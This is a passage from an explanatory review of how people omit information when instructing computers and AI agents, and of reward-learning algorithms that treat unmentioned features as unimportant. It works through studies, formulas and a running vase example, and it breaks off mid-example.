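Speakers choose their words partly by guessing what the listener knows. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of someone in Edinburgh who says "the Scott Monument" to a local but describes it to a visitor as a tall pointy monument. Speakers can revise such guesses quickly. The review cites Isaacs and Clark's 1987 study of conversations between experts and novices as evidence that people adjust when a listener seems not to know a term. In a 1997 study by Bortfeld and Brennan, native English speakers picked up odd phrases such as "the chair that can go back and forth" from non-native speakers who were having trouble understanding.

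Speakers are slow to drop detail they no longer need. In a 1996 experiment by Brennan and Clark, people had to say "pennyloafer" to pick out one shoe among several. They often kept saying "pennyloafer" later, when there was only one shoe and "shoe" would have been enough. Extra detail can therefore be left over from an earlier exchange, and a listener who takes it as a sign of importance will sometimes be wrong.

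### Computers presented as basic or advanced

To isolate the effect of a belief about the listener, researchers have to keep the listener's behaviour the same. Branigan's group did this with a picture game in which participants typed the names of objects for a partner in another room. The researchers told them the partner was either a person or a computer, but it was always a program with scripted replies.

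In one version, participants named the same object twice, usually with an ordinary word such as "bench", and saw each time that the partner had chosen the right picture. The partner then used a word that people rarely chose unprompted, such as "seat". When participants named the object again, they switched to the partner's word 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer and 15% of the time if they thought it was a person, even though their own word had already worked.

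In another experiment, everyone knew their partner was a computer, but the start-up screen differed. Some people saw a "Basic version" with a copyright date of 1987 and a magazine review that praised its low price. Others saw an "Advanced version: Professional edition" with a current date and a review that praised its sophisticated technology. Both versions behaved identically and made no errors. People still rated the advanced version as more competent, and they copied the basic version's words more often.

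*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports both patterns across five experiments covering speech and typing.

Copying the computer's word takes no extra effort, so a participant might do it to be safe, even after concluding that the computer would understand "bench". But a similar experiment with supposedly human partners suggests that beliefs about computers are slow to change. When participants got no feedback, they copied a "non-native speaker" more than a "native speaker". Once they could see that the partner understood the participants' own words, this difference disappeared. The same kind of feedback did not remove the difference between the basic and advanced computers.

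These results concern the choice between two words for one object. They suggest that people expected little of computers at the time, but they don't show whether people gave computers more warnings or fuller instructions.

People did adapt the length of their messages, which is closer to the question of what they leave unstated. In a 1991 study by Brennan, described in the 2010 review, people typed questions to a hidden human they believed was either a person or a computer. At first they wrote shorter messages to the "computer". By the second half of the conversation this difference had disappeared, and length depended on whether the partner's answers were long or short. An agent that gives brief answers may therefore get briefer instructions, whatever the instructor thinks of its abilities.

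*User representations of computer systems in human-computer speech interaction* (Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon, 1993) followed twelve people who phoned a travel agent in three sessions, a week apart. A human experimenter played the agent for everyone, but six callers believed they were talking to a computer. The computer group simplified and controlled their language more and produced more utterances, but the two groups did not differ significantly on most structural and pragmatic features. Both groups became more concise over the three sessions. Those who thought they were talking to a person also changed how they solved the travel problems, while the computer group kept the same strategies. With six people in each group, the study could easily have missed real differences.

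### Requests to chatbots

People are now familiar with computers that can hold a conversation, so these experiments may reveal little about what they expect today. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compares 1,000 messages sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from English conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. For requests to carry out a task, it records whether the message named the action. "Translate the text below" names it, while "here's the song" leaves the chatbot to infer that the user wants a translation.

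| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task requests that name the action | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| The same, first messages only | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| The same, later messages only | 59.2% | 43.6% |
| Requests with "please" or similar | 16.2% | 10.9% |

The 2025 sample had more follow-up messages, which can rely on what came before. That accounts for only part of the change, because the share also fell among first messages.

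Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to treat the chatbot as good at working out what they mean. But they acknowledge that ChatGPT had gained many new users by 2025, so the change could have happened without anyone altering their habits. Technical users may be moving the other way, since a preliminary sample linked to a ChatGPT discussion forum, where people exchange advice on writing prompts, gave the opposite results.

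Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, so they could distinguish changes in individual users from the effect of new users joining. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Message complexity, measured by average sentence length, rose by only 6–10%. Across all users it rose about three times as much, mainly because people who joined later wrote differently from the start. Frequent users wrote more complex messages than occasional users from their earliest conversations.

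This makes new users a likely explanation for much of the change at ChatGPT too, although the product, the period and the measure were all different. If Copilot users were learning what it could infer, their sentence length hardly showed it. The learning could have shown in the number of constraints in a request, which neither study counted. A sentence can grow longer because the user adds a requirement or a courtesy, and someone who shortens "translate this to English" to "to English" leaves out nothing the chatbot needs.

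People change more visibly within a single conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that users' messages tend to become shorter and simpler after the first, and suggests that people put the most care into that one. In *From Prompts to Propositions* (2025), students whose first prompt failed to solve a programming problem began to add requirements or change the ones they had given. Instructors will correct an expectation that was too high when they can see the failure, but not when the agent breaks a rule about something they never check.

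### Why a better agent may get longer instructions

People may say more to a more capable agent, although it seems natural that they would say less. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 participants tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, and had to make at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly gave some participants DALL-E 2 and others its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had. People with the better model wrote longer prompts and produced closer copies.

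Jahani and colleagues then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This produced about half of the improvement, so the other half came from the way people had adapted their prompts. A third group used DALL-E 3 with a language model that rewrote their prompts without telling them, typically by adding detail. The rewriting removed 58% of the better model's advantage, because an agent that doesn't know what the instructor is looking at can fill gaps wrongly.

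The researchers also offer a simple model of effort. If θ is the capability of the system, s the user's skill and x the effort put into the prompt, the quality of the result is

Q = 1 − exp(−θ·s·x)

Each unit of effort costs k, and the user chooses the effort that makes Q − k·x as large as possible:

x* = ln(θ·s / k) / (θ·s)

Jahani and colleagues say that the best effort rises with capability. In this formula it does so only until θ·s reaches about 2.7 times k, after which it falls. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, the figures are:

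| Capability θ | Best effort x* | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.90 |

Describing things carefully is a waste of time with a very weak system, worthwhile with a somewhat better one, and less necessary with a very good one. So we can't predict whether someone will write more or less just from knowing that they believe a system is capable.

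Instructors' beliefs about what the agent can do also matter. DALL-E 3 was better at following a detailed description, but no model could guess which picture a participant had been given. Someone moving boxes might think that an agent is excellent at following instructions but doubt that it knows about vases, and would therefore give it long instructions. Only confidence in the agent's ability to fill gaps raises d.

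People have little basis for such confidence. With another person, they can draw on their own knowledge of what people know. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) argues that people cannot predict a language model's output from their own knowledge, because no human mind has learned from as much data.

### Overrating and underrating the agent

Instructors leave out necessary information when they overrate an agent and give unnecessary explanations when they underrate it. In the vase calculation, a broken vase was a loss of 10 to an instructor who cared about it, and giving a warning, which always worked, was a loss of 1. Suppose the agent takes care without a warning 20% of the time, but the instructor believes it does so 95% of the time. The instructor expects an average loss of 0.5 from saying nothing, so they don't give the warning. The actual average loss is 8, which is 7 more than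 if they had given it.

If the agent takes care 95% of the time but the instructor thinks it does so 20% of the time, the instructor gives a warning, with a loss of 1, when silence would have meant a loss of 0.5. This mistake adds only 0.5 to the loss. On these numbers, an instructor who is unsure about an agent should lean towards saying too much.

That calculation assumes that the agent takes the warning at face value. But a needless warning can suggest more than it states, as the remark that John had paid the cashier did. The agent may infer that the vase is special and the lamp beside it is not. That inference would be wrong if the instructor only thought that machines were clumsy and wanted ordinary care for both.

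The agent can look in the rest of the message for signs that the instructor underrates it. Someone who also explains that doors need to be opened before walking through them is probably spelling out everything, so their warning about the vase carries no special emphasis. But if they don't mention the lamp, they may not mind what happens to it, or they may have overlooked it.

A copyright date and an invented review on the start-up screens changed how people spoke to identical programs, which suggests that such beliefs could easily go wrong. A product's name or advertising might likewise lead customers to overrate an agent, and the agent would see only their short instructions. Researchers could test this by giving people the same household robot with different descriptions, asking them to write its instructions, and counting the warnings. They could also measure d directly by asking participants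 how likely the robot was to avoid the vase if they said nothing.

### How partners build a shorthand

Instructions also become shorter when two people repeat a task together. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argued that people in conversation try to minimise their joint effort, so a speaker tries a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on. In an example from *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), two people first needed 54 words and six turns to agree on which abstract figure one of them meant. They needed 11 words by the third round and four by the sixth.

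*Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) studied the same process with building instructions. In each of 49 pairs, one person saw a picture of two towers, each made of four blocks, and typed instructions. The other built the towers but could not reply. The first person watched the blocks being placed, and both learned at the end how closely the result matched the picture. There were only three different towers, and each pair of towers came up four times.

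The instructions got about 11 words shorter with each repetition, while the results became more accurate. People described single blocks at first, such as a horizontal blue one, and later more often named a whole tower, such as "the C shape". Different pairs' language became less alike between the first round and the last, even though everyone was building the same towers.

McCarthy and colleagues explain this with a speaker who weighs the risk of being misunderstood against the length of the instructions:

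U = (1 − β) × (sum of ln P for each step) − β × (number of steps)

P is the probability that the builder will carry out a step as intended, and β measures how much the speaker minds long instructions. A β of 0.3 matched people's behaviour best. To simplify the model, suppose that describing a tower block by block takes four steps, all of which the builder is certain to understand. This description scores 0.7 × ln 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −1.2. Calling the tower "the C shape" takes one step and scores 0.7 × ln q − 0.3, where q is the probability that the builder understands the phrase. The short version scores higher when q is above about 28%.

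That threshold is low, but a misplaced block did no harm. For tasks where mistakes do serious harm, β should be smaller. At β = 0.1, the short version is better only when q is above about 72%.

"The C shape" is a complete instruction for a builder who has learned that it stands for the same four blocks as before. A new builder wouldn't know from it which blocks to use or where to put them.

### When the partner forgets or changes

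A chatbot that has forgotten earlier conversations is like the new builder. In the model, q has dropped, and a speaker who knows this should go back to describing blocks. When q is 10% and β is 0.3, for example, "the C shape" scores −1.9, which is worse than the full description. But the speaker has to notice the change. Jahani and colleagues told participants that the image generator remembered nothing between attempts. People who use an agent with partial memory may not know which of their past instructions it still has.

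Habits make the problem worse. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations between 7,955 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They separated the content of each request from the phrases around it, such as "can you help me". Users kept bringing new kinds of task, but within about five conversations they settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests. These differed between users, so there was no sign that everyone was learning the same best method.

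People seem to change these habits when they switch to a new model. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their last few requests to GPT-3.5 were phrased much alike, but their first few to GPT-4 were phrased clearly differently. The comparison shows a change in phrasing, but not whether people gave more or less detail. These people had also chosen to try GPT-4, perhaps for a different sort of task, and they may be unusual. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection whose users, according to Hicke and Tomlinson, most resemble Copilot's heaviest users.

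People who have no choice about a change of model may be less ready for it. Zhu and colleagues mention that users complained when OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, because they found that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. Even an improved model can leave people with instructions that are poorly suited to it. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 produced only half of the possible gain when used with DALL-E 3.

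A new agent can tell that a phrase like "the C shape" refers to something it hasn't been told about, and can ask. It has no such clue about warnings that the instructor stopped giving. Suppose the instructor warned the old agent about the vase in January, saw that it always walked round the vase afterwards, and never mentioned it again. By June the instructor's d is close to 1, for good reason. If a new version without those memories arrives in July, it will hear only "Take these boxes to the spare room", which is also what someone who had never cared about the vase would say.

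## Algorithms that treat unmentioned features as unimportant

When an instructor says only "Take these boxes to the spare room", the designer of the agent's learning algorithm must decide how much weight the agent should give to things the instructor didn't mention, such as a vase. Several researchers have chosen to assume that these things don't matter.

The assumption is attractive because an agent learning from few examples can easily pick up a false preference, such as the liking for carpets that Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred. An agent that starts with most weights set to zero has fewer to learn and will make fewer such mistakes.

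### A penalty for going unmentioned

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. The learner had eight seconds, enough to reach one corner of the screen, and then the teacher could send chat messages. Each pair played ten rounds for a small bonus.

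The researchers then built programs to take the learner's place. The *literal learner* handles a message in three steps:

1. It measures how positive or negative the message is, as a number ζ (zeta) between −30 and 30.
2. It works out which features the message is about. "Good job" is about whatever the learner has just collected, "top left would have been better" is about the shapes in that corner, and "pink squares are good" is about pink squares.
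3. It adjusts its estimates of the weights to account for ζ, using Bayesian linear regression:

ζ = f·w + noise

Here f lists how much the message concerns each feature, and w lists the weights. Each weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, which makes values between −10 and 10 plausible, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. For a message about a single feature, the update is

new weight = old weight + v / (v + 0.5) × (ζ − old weight)

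where v is the variance of the current estimate. Since v starts at 25, the first message about a feature moves its weight 98% of the way to ζ.

The *pragmatic learner* has two extra rules, loosely based on Grice's maxims. It treats a neutral message such as "pink circles" as praise, with ζ = 15. After each update, it makes a second one, with ζ = −30, to all the features that the first did not involve. Sumers and colleagues tried different values and chose −30 because it worked best.

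Suppose there were only two kinds of shape, and the teacher praised pink squares in the first message, with ζ = 13. The weight of pink squares would rise from 0 to 12.7, and that of the other kind would fall from 0 to −29.4. The real game had nine kinds, made from three colours and three shapes, and the second update covered all the unmentioned ones at once.

The researchers describe this as gradually decaying the weights of unmentioned features, but the rule pushes those weights below zero, so it treats unmentioned features as bad rather than unimportant. That was probably a good assumption in this game. Teachers rarely described the bad shapes, so most of those would have gone unmentioned, and a learner with eight seconds did well to head for shapes it knew were good.

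Another 148 people each taught one of the programs. The literal learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, a neural network trained on the original games 35.0%, and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%. They had an advantage over the programs because they saw their score after each round, but their average includes some who ignored their teachers.

The researchers tested the two extra rules only together, so the second update may not account for all of the 8-point gain. The rules helped most with messages that described features. When the researchers replayed such messages from the original games, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal learner 40.6.

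### Swapping the features nobody named

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two options they prefer, but a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also asked people which option was better on each feature and which features had mattered to their choice. They then assumed that any feature the person hadn't named was irrelevant.

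In their example, someone is choosing between two mushrooms with two features each. Say the first is the amount of poison and the second is height. The person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and says that the poison decided it. From the choice alone, a learner might conclude that the person dislikes tall mushrooms. The method therefore swaps the heights and adds a second, invented choice to the training data:

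- Original: ⟨0, 1⟩ preferred to ⟨10, 2⟩
- Invented: ⟨0, 2⟩ preferred to ⟨10, 1⟩

The training loss for each choice is −ln of the probability that the current weights give to it. With w1 as the weight on poison and w2 as the weight on height, the losses are

original: ln(1 + exp(10·w1 + w2))

invented: ln(1 + exp(10·w1 − w2))

A learner that attributes the choice entirely to height, with w1 = 0 and w2 = −5, has a loss of about 0.01 on the original choice but about 5 on the invented one. For any value of w1, the sum of the two losses is smallest when w2 is zero.

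The method gains more from each answer when there are more features. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person names one, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five, so one choice becomes 32 choices.

Peng and colleagues considered two versions of the assumption. If an unnamed feature is *irrelevant in general*, the method may give it any value in the invented choices. If it is *irrelevant for these values*, the method may only swap the two values that the person saw. They used the second version because it is more cautious.

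Suppose a customer prefers a $200 flight to a $210 one and says they chose it for the airline. The cautious version swaps the two prices, which is reasonable because $10 evidently made little difference. The general version would also create an example in which the customer picks the same airline at $2,000, which the answer doesn't justify. The cautious version suits features that matter but don't distinguish the options offered. However, a model with a single weight for price will still apply what it learns from a $10 difference to every price difference.

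The researchers first tested the method on simulated people who cared about one, three or all six features of a mushroom and always named exactly those. The full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than methods that used only part of the information, and its lead was largest when few features mattered. The researchers also used 20 descriptions that people had written for the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, which GPT-4 turned into lists of relevant features. With these lists, the full method learned faster than a method that used only comparisons.

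Finally, 36 people each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Twelve only chose between mushrooms, twelve also compared them feature by feature, and twelve did both and described what had mattered. The last group's answers again produced the most accurate rewards. That group did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only made choices, while the second group found the task harder and took longer. Oddly, the group with the most to do found the work easier than the second group, but with only 12 people in each group, this could be chance.

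### Masking parts of the scene

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, applied a similar assumption to inverse reinforcement learning, with demonstrations and spoken-style instructions together. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot's description of the scene consists of 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the other objects. The method works like this:

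1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", it should keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop.
2. During training, the method adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number at a time and recalculates the reward.
3. It penalises any change in the reward:

penalty = sum over j of (1 − m_j) × |r(scene with number j changed) − r(scene)|

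total loss = loss on the demonstrations + λ × penalty

Here m_j is the mark for number j, r is the learned reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If only the laptop matters, moving the person should not change the reward.

When the reward is a weighted sum, adding 0.5 on average to a feature changes the reward by half the size of its weight. The penalty on each irrelevant feature is therefore proportional to the size of its weight. The robot can still learn to give such a feature weight if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

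A simpler method is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but then the learner can't discover from demonstrations that one of them mattered after all. Hwang and colleagues compared zeroing with the soft penalty. With perfect marks, both beat an earlier method that used the instruction but no marks. With GPT-4o's marks, which contained errors, zeroing performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft penalty still worked well.

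In simulation, the researchers measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two routes. The soft penalty did up to 15% better than the earlier method and needed up to 4.7 times less data. For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then compared the route each method chose with the best one available. The loss from choosing a worse route was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method when GPT-4o made the marks, and 59.4% smaller when the marks were perfect.

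### Completing "Stay away"

The same researchers also gave the robot incomplete instructions. Some left out the object ("Stay away"), and others left out what to do about it ("Table").

To complete the instructions, a second language model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the instruction was "Stay away" and the demonstration kept further from the table than the shortest path did, GPT-5 could infer that the person meant the table. If the demonstration avoided two objects, GPT-5 could return two instructions.

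The six simple preferences were to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The model's suggestions included the right preference 76.4% of the time, and it usually gave just one suggestion. The researchers then checked how well GPT-4o marked the relevant numbers for each kind of instruction.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
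| Completed by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Given an incomplete instruction, GPT-4o had low precision because it kept too many numbers, which is a safer mistake than dropping ones that matter. Completing the instructions removed many of the extra numbers but also a few that mattered.

"Stay away" has the same kind of gap as "bake for 30 minutes", since the wording shows that an object is missing. "Stay close to the table" sounds complete even if the person also wants the coffee kept away from the laptop. A detour around the laptop in the demonstration would be a clue, but the researchers told GPT-5 to keep the exact wording of the original command and only fill in what was missing, so it could not add a second requirement about the laptop.

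### Preferences drawn at random

The people in these experiments taught the agent assigned preferences rather than their own. In the game with coloured shapes, the researchers gave each teacher one of 36 reward functions, made by shuffling which colours and shapes were valuable. The mushroom preferences had randomly chosen features and weights, and the participants learned to read them off a chart. The flight preferences were also random, which is why more stops are good in one description. The experts who guided the robot arm demonstrated preferences from a list.

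This design is sensible because the researchers know the right answer and can measure how close the learner gets to it, and because the learner can't do well just by guessing what people usually like. But it also removes everything that a teacher could take for granted. Nobody would expect a stranger to know that pink squares are worth more than blue circles, so a teacher who wants the learner to collect pink squares has to say so. In the earlier calculation, this means d is low for every feature, as it was for the order of the boxes but not for the vase.

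Each simulated preference for the robot arm has a plus, a minus or a zero for each of five features, which makes 242 combinations, excluding the one with five zeros. In 81 of them the person wants the coffee kept away from the laptop (a minus), in 81 the person wants it close (a plus), and in 80 the laptop doesn't matter. The average weight is therefore zero, which is the best guess for a robot that has been told nothing about the laptop. Hardly any real laptop owners want coffee close to their laptops, so the best guess for them is well below zero.

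Common sense could even lower the robot's score. Suppose the instruction is to stay close to the table, and GPT-4o also keeps the laptop's position because coffee damages electronics. If the assigned preference gives the laptop a zero, the researchers' scoring counts that as an error. GPT-4o's precision on clear instructions was 0.79, so about a fifth of the numbers it kept were counted as errors, and the score doesn't show how many were like the laptop and how many were simple mistakes.

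In some of the tests, the simulated mushroom pickers were also designed to name every feature they cared about, so any feature they didn't name had a weight of zero. Those tests show how much an agent gains when the assumption is true, but not how often people leave out features they care about.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that assuming unmentioned features are unimportant helps when an agent can learn someone's preferences only from that person, but they provide no evidence that the assumption is safe when people leave something out because everyone knows it.

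### What would happen to the vase

Under the rule with ζ = −30, how the agent treats the vase would depend on how the designer had defined the feature. In the table of weights at the start, the feature is the number of vases broken. If it went unmentioned, the rule would give it a negative weight, and the agent would protect the vase. But if the feature were the number of vases left standing, the rule would give that a negative weight, and the agent would have a reason to knock the vase over. The rule would also penalize taking the largest box first, although the instructor has no preference about that.

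The swapping method needs a comparison, so suppose the instructor watches two recordings in which all the boxes arrive and the vase survives, and prefers the one that took 9 minutes to the one that took 12, "because it was quicker". The cautious version doesn't affect the vase's weight, because the vase is intact in both recordings and swapping its condition changes nothing. The general version would add a made-up comparison in which the instructor prefers 9 minutes with a broken vase to 12 minutes with an intact one. With a weight of −1 per minute, that preference holds only if the penalty for a broken vase is less than 3 points, and the true penalty is 50.

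If the vase did break in one recording, the instructor would see it and probably mention it. People are also likely to say more when asked what mattered than when asking for boxes to be moved. Silence is therefore better evidence of indifference in the mushroom study than in an ordinary instruction.

With masking, the result depends first on whether the language model marks the vase as relevant. Hwang and colleagues prompted the model to decide what the robot needs to pay attention to, given the instruction. The instruction is about boxes and a room, so the model might well mark the vase as irrelevant. If the penalty is soft, the robot could still learn from demonstrations to take the vase into account.

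Suppose the instructor demonstrates the job and always takes the careful route. As before, that route scores 48, the short cut scores 51 minus the size of the vase's weight, and β is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the vase's weight is the only one to learn, and each demonstration carries one penalty of λ × 0.5 × the size of that weight.

| Treatment of the vase | Learned weight | Score of the short cut | Route the agent takes |
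|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.05 | −14 | 37 | Careful |
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 51 | Short cut |
| Deleted | 0 | 51 | Short cut |

With a small penalty, the agent learns a weight much closer to zero than the true −50, but still strong enough to protect the vase. With a larger penalty, the weight stays at zero despite the demonstrations. An agent that has only the sentence has no demonstrations to move the weight from zero, so it would take the shortcut even with a small penalty.

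### Tests with preferences that people share

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated robot arm on preferences that a person might reasonably leave unsaid. For example, when the instruction was "Sweep the food into the sink", the demonstrator swept around the stove if it was hot and straight across it otherwise, but the instruction never mentioned the stove. The study included nine such hidden preferences, among them avoiding sharp objects and not putting things down on electronics.

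One method also made the indifference assumption, keeping only the objects that a language model considered relevant to the instruction. The researchers' own method looked for pairs of demonstrations that differed in ways the instruction couldn't explain, and asked GPT-4 what preference might explain the difference. It tended to do better, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. The researchers tested each learned behaviour on only five scenes, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences. A real robot trained with their method also learned to walk around a laptop after demonstrations in which the only electronic object was a drill.

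Other methods rely on the person's corrections. *FLEX*, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), changes the robot's list of features after a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It can add the laptop, broaden that feature to all electronics and remove features that don't matter. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, it scored at least 0.91 in each of seven simple scenarios. A method that could only remove features from a long list scored from 0.43 to 1.00. But a correction usually comes after the robot has done something wrong, which may be too late to prevent damage.

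A robot could instead ask before it acts. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that methods for learning from demonstrations usually take inconsistent behaviour as a sign that a feature has little weight. In their model, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β1·w1·f1 + β2·w2·f2 + ...)

where each β is the attention that the person paid to that feature. The demonstrations depend only on β times w. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have been attending to it, and no amount of the same data will reveal which.

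Their robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study, all 12 participants knew that the mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it asked for more demonstrations without saying why, the reward got worse by 0.018. Part of that difference comes from the training method, which gave the named feature extra emphasis. Still, people who knew all four aims did not reliably convey them unprompted.

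This method also discards features that seem irrelevant, but it asks the language model a different question than *Masked IRL* does. It asks which features a typical person would consider necessary for doing the task safely and successfully. The model would probably include a vase in a hallway, even if the instruction didn't mention it.

Assuming indifference is still useful once the agent has applied such a test. In simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues also tried a version of their robot that only pulled the weights of apparently irrelevant objects towards zero. It learned faster than the standard method but more slowly than the full version.

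## From the present choice to later ones

A customer is choosing among three $200 flights, one each from JetBlue, Delta and American. The customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" and doesn't mention price, because all three cost the same. A month later the JetBlue flight costs $350 and the other two still cost $200. An agent that had given price a weight of zero would book JetBlue again, which would be a mistake if the customer would pay only $100 extra to fly JetBlue.

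Suppose a flight's score is w1 if it is with JetBlue, plus w2 times its price. By the usual rule for noisy choices, the probability that the customer picks JetBlue from the first set is

exp(β(w1 + 200·w2)) / [exp(β(w1 + 200·w2)) + 2·exp(β·200·w2)] = exp(β·w1) / [exp(β·w1) + 2]

Because price cancels out when the options are compared, a customer who hates spending money and one who never thinks about it are equally likely to choose JetBlue. The agent therefore can't learn from the choice how much the customer cares about price.

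An agent may still learn something from the wording of an instruction. A customer who only wants one particular flight booked has no reason to mention price, but one who is training an assistant to book flights all year does. If the second customer never mentions price, it probably matters less to them. The agent's inference should therefore depend on the *horizon*, the number of present and future decisions that the speaker wants an utterance to guide.

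### A customer with two aims

Lin and colleagues modelled a customer who wants the right flight now but also wants the assistant to learn. If u is what the customer says and w is the customer's set of weights, then

P(u | w, flights) = α × P_action(u | w, flights) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w)

P_action is the probability that the customer says u to pick out the best flight on offer. P_reward is the probability that they say u to describe their preferences in general, whatever the flights. The customer's "nearsightedness", α, is between 0 and 1. At 1 they think only about the present booking, and at 0 only about describing their preferences. The agent then infers the weights from the words, as any pragmatic listener does.

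Here is a small example with invented numbers. The JetBlue flight costs $400, the other two cost $200, and the customer asks for "the JetBlue flight". Three kinds of customer would want that flight, and the agent thinks they are equally likely:

- one who likes JetBlue and doesn't mind the price
- one who likes JetBlue even more, but also likes low prices
- one who likes expensive flights and doesn't mind which airline

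"The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" pick out the same flight, so a customer who cares only about this booking uses each phrase half the time. If the customers care only about conveying their general tastes, the first always mentions JetBlue, the second mentions JetBlue half the time and low prices half the time, and the third never mentions JetBlue. When α is 0.5, both aims count equally, and the three customers say "the JetBlue flight" with probabilities 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

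| α | Doesn't mind the price | Likes low prices | Likes high prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

With α at 0.5, the probability that the customer likes JetBlue rises from 67% to 83%. The agent also has some evidence that the customer doesn't prefer expensive flights, because a customer who did would often have said "expensive". But there is still a one-in-three chance that the customer likes low prices and accepted this one to fly JetBlue. The lower α is, the more the agent can take silence about price as a sign of indifference.

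### Results from the booking game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 games between pairs of online workers. Each game had six rounds, with three new flights per round but the same preferences throughout. The customer described the best flight in the first round. After that, the assistant could guess the best flight, which earned 25 points if correct and lost 100 if not, or give up 20 points for another message. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would be useful later. Some did, listing the airlines they liked and disliked, while others wrote messages such as "i like the flight that is $64".

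The researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing. After each message, a program estimated the customer's weights and used them to choose one flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the program used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the customer wanted (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of tastes (α = 0) | 57.8% |
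| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |

The paper's headline 12% improvement is relative to the first row, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. The gain over the second row is only 1.3 points. For comparison, a program given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%.

The description was most useful after one or two messages, because people tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about. But they often repeated the same features in later rounds, while each new choice of flight gave the program some information about all eight features. So with enough rounds, an agent can learn how much a customer cares about price even if the customer never mentions it, as long as the flights differ in price.

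Considering what else the customer could have said also helped. Two versions of the program that inferred preferences directly from the message, without comparing it with alternatives, scored 53.6% and 52.7%, a drop of 5 to 6 points. Ignoring the chosen flight lowered the score much less.

The researchers used the same α for every message, although customers clearly differed. Always choosing whichever of the two single-aim models would do better after each message would score 62.9%, but it is hard to tell from one sentence which model that is. Someone who says they like the cheap JetBlue flight may like JetBlue in general, or may be using the name only to identify the flight.

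### How many choices lie ahead

In their study of mushroom foragers, Sumers and colleagues replaced α with the horizon itself. A guide advises a tourist who will pick one mushroom from each of H patches. The guide can see the first patch but not the others, and chooses what to say by its usefulness:

U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

If H is 1, only the present patch counts. If H is 4, later patches have three quarters of the weight.

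A mushroom's value is the sum of the points for its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). The guide can give an *instruction*, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a *description*, such as "Green is +2". A tourist given an instruction picks at random if they can't find that mushroom. One given a description favours or avoids mushrooms with that feature and assumes nothing about the others.

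Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The formulas in the paper then give these values for three things the guide might say:

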